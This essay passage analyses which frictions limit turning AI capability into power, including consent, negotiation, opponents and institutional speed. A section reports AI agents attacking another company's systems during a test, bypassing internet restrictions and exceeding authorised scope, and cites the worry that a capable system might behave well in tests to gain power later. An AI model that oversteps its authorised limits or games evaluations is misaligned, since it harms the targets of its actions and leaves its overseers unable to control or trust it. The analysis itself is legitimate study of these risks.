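An actor often needs consent from the people who help it and from the people it wants to influence. AI could replace many of the helpers, such as engineers, clerks and perhaps eventually soldiers, which is why people who study AI-enabled coups worry about it. But it can't replace the people the actor wants to influence, because power, as Dahl defines it, is the ability to change what other people do.

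Better negotiation doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a company would pay up to $50 million for a permit and a town would accept $30 million or more. A skilled negotiator might get the permit for $31 million and an unskilled one for $49 million. If the town wants at least $60 million, neither could get it. An AI negotiator might talk the town into lowering its minimum, but the town can use AI to check the company's claims.

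An actor may also stop needing what the other side supplies. A country that learned to make its own chip-printing machines would no longer have to persuade the Netherlands to sell them. This would protect the country from Dutch pressure but give it no new influence over Dutch policy.

Faster technology can make slow human decisions a bigger obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare technology advancing ten times faster to a century in which people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments would have less time to consider each new development, and technology would advance further while an actor waited for their approval.

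Opponents may act against a leader before it converts its advantage into power. Pruet and colleagues argue that the danger of a first strike is smaller if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because a weaker state can tolerate being behind. A developer or government that convinces its rivals its AI will soon give it control may therefore provoke resistance that keeps it from gaining that control.

### Whether the AI does what its holder intends

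Unlike oil and warheads, AI can also pursue a task in ways its holder did not authorise, which can slow its conversion into power. This repeatedly held OpenAI back in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test, it announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new incident in September led it to pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

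Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a further delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the delay was short, but the release does not prove that the problem was solved.

More capable AI can make this friction worse, because its holder will give it more to do. If a system exceeds its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, that happens about once every ten days at 1,000 tasks a day, but 100 times a day at a million tasks a day. The failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 10 million to bring that back to once every ten days. The holder could hire people to check the work, but would then depend again on the skilled staff AI was supposed to replace.

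MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a more capable system might behave well during tests to gain power later, which would make good test results less reassuring. If that happened, greater capability could give more power to the AI system and less to its holder.

### Which frictions capability could remove

The table assumes that AI keeps improving. Each test would show whether a friction is weakening in practice.

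| What better AI could do | Friction | Reason | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Shortage of skilled staff | AI can do the planning, design and paperwork itself | A newcomer matches an experienced rival without hiring more specialists |
| Remove it | Old, incompatible software | Connecting systems is mostly programming, which engineers can check | A ministry replaces its AI supplier in days instead of months |
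| Shorten it | Building factories and power stations | Robots can work all night, but materials still have to arrive and set | Months from approval to first output, for projects of similar size |
| Shorten it | Experiments and trials | Simulation can replace some tests, but not all | Years from discovery to a working sensor or an approved drug |
| Shorten it | Reorganising institutions | AI can draft new procedures, but people have to agree to them | The share of large firms reporting an effect on earnings, 37 percent in 2026 |
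| Leave it | Consent of the people an actor wants to influence | They can refuse, and may have alternatives | How often governments and voters give way on issues unrelated to AI |
| Leave it | Opponents with similar AI | Each side's gains partly cancel the other's | Months between the best model and the best one its rivals can run |
| Leave it, or make it worse | AI that exceeds its instructions | Greater ability does not guarantee obedience | Serious unauthorised actions per million tasks, and in total |

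Reorganisation is the hardest of these frictions to classify. A new company can design its work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, so competition could remove the friction in some industries even if existing firms never changed. Courts, armies and tax offices have no such competitors, and a government that wants to replace them needs the consent of many of the people who work there or depend on them.

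Rivals' access to similar AI also limits how much power a leader can gain, but only while those rivals stay close behind. If the lag grew from months to years, or if capability began doubling every few weeks, the leader could gain a large advantage before rivals had a comparable system. The leader would still have to build whatever the AI designed, and rivals could see the construction sites.
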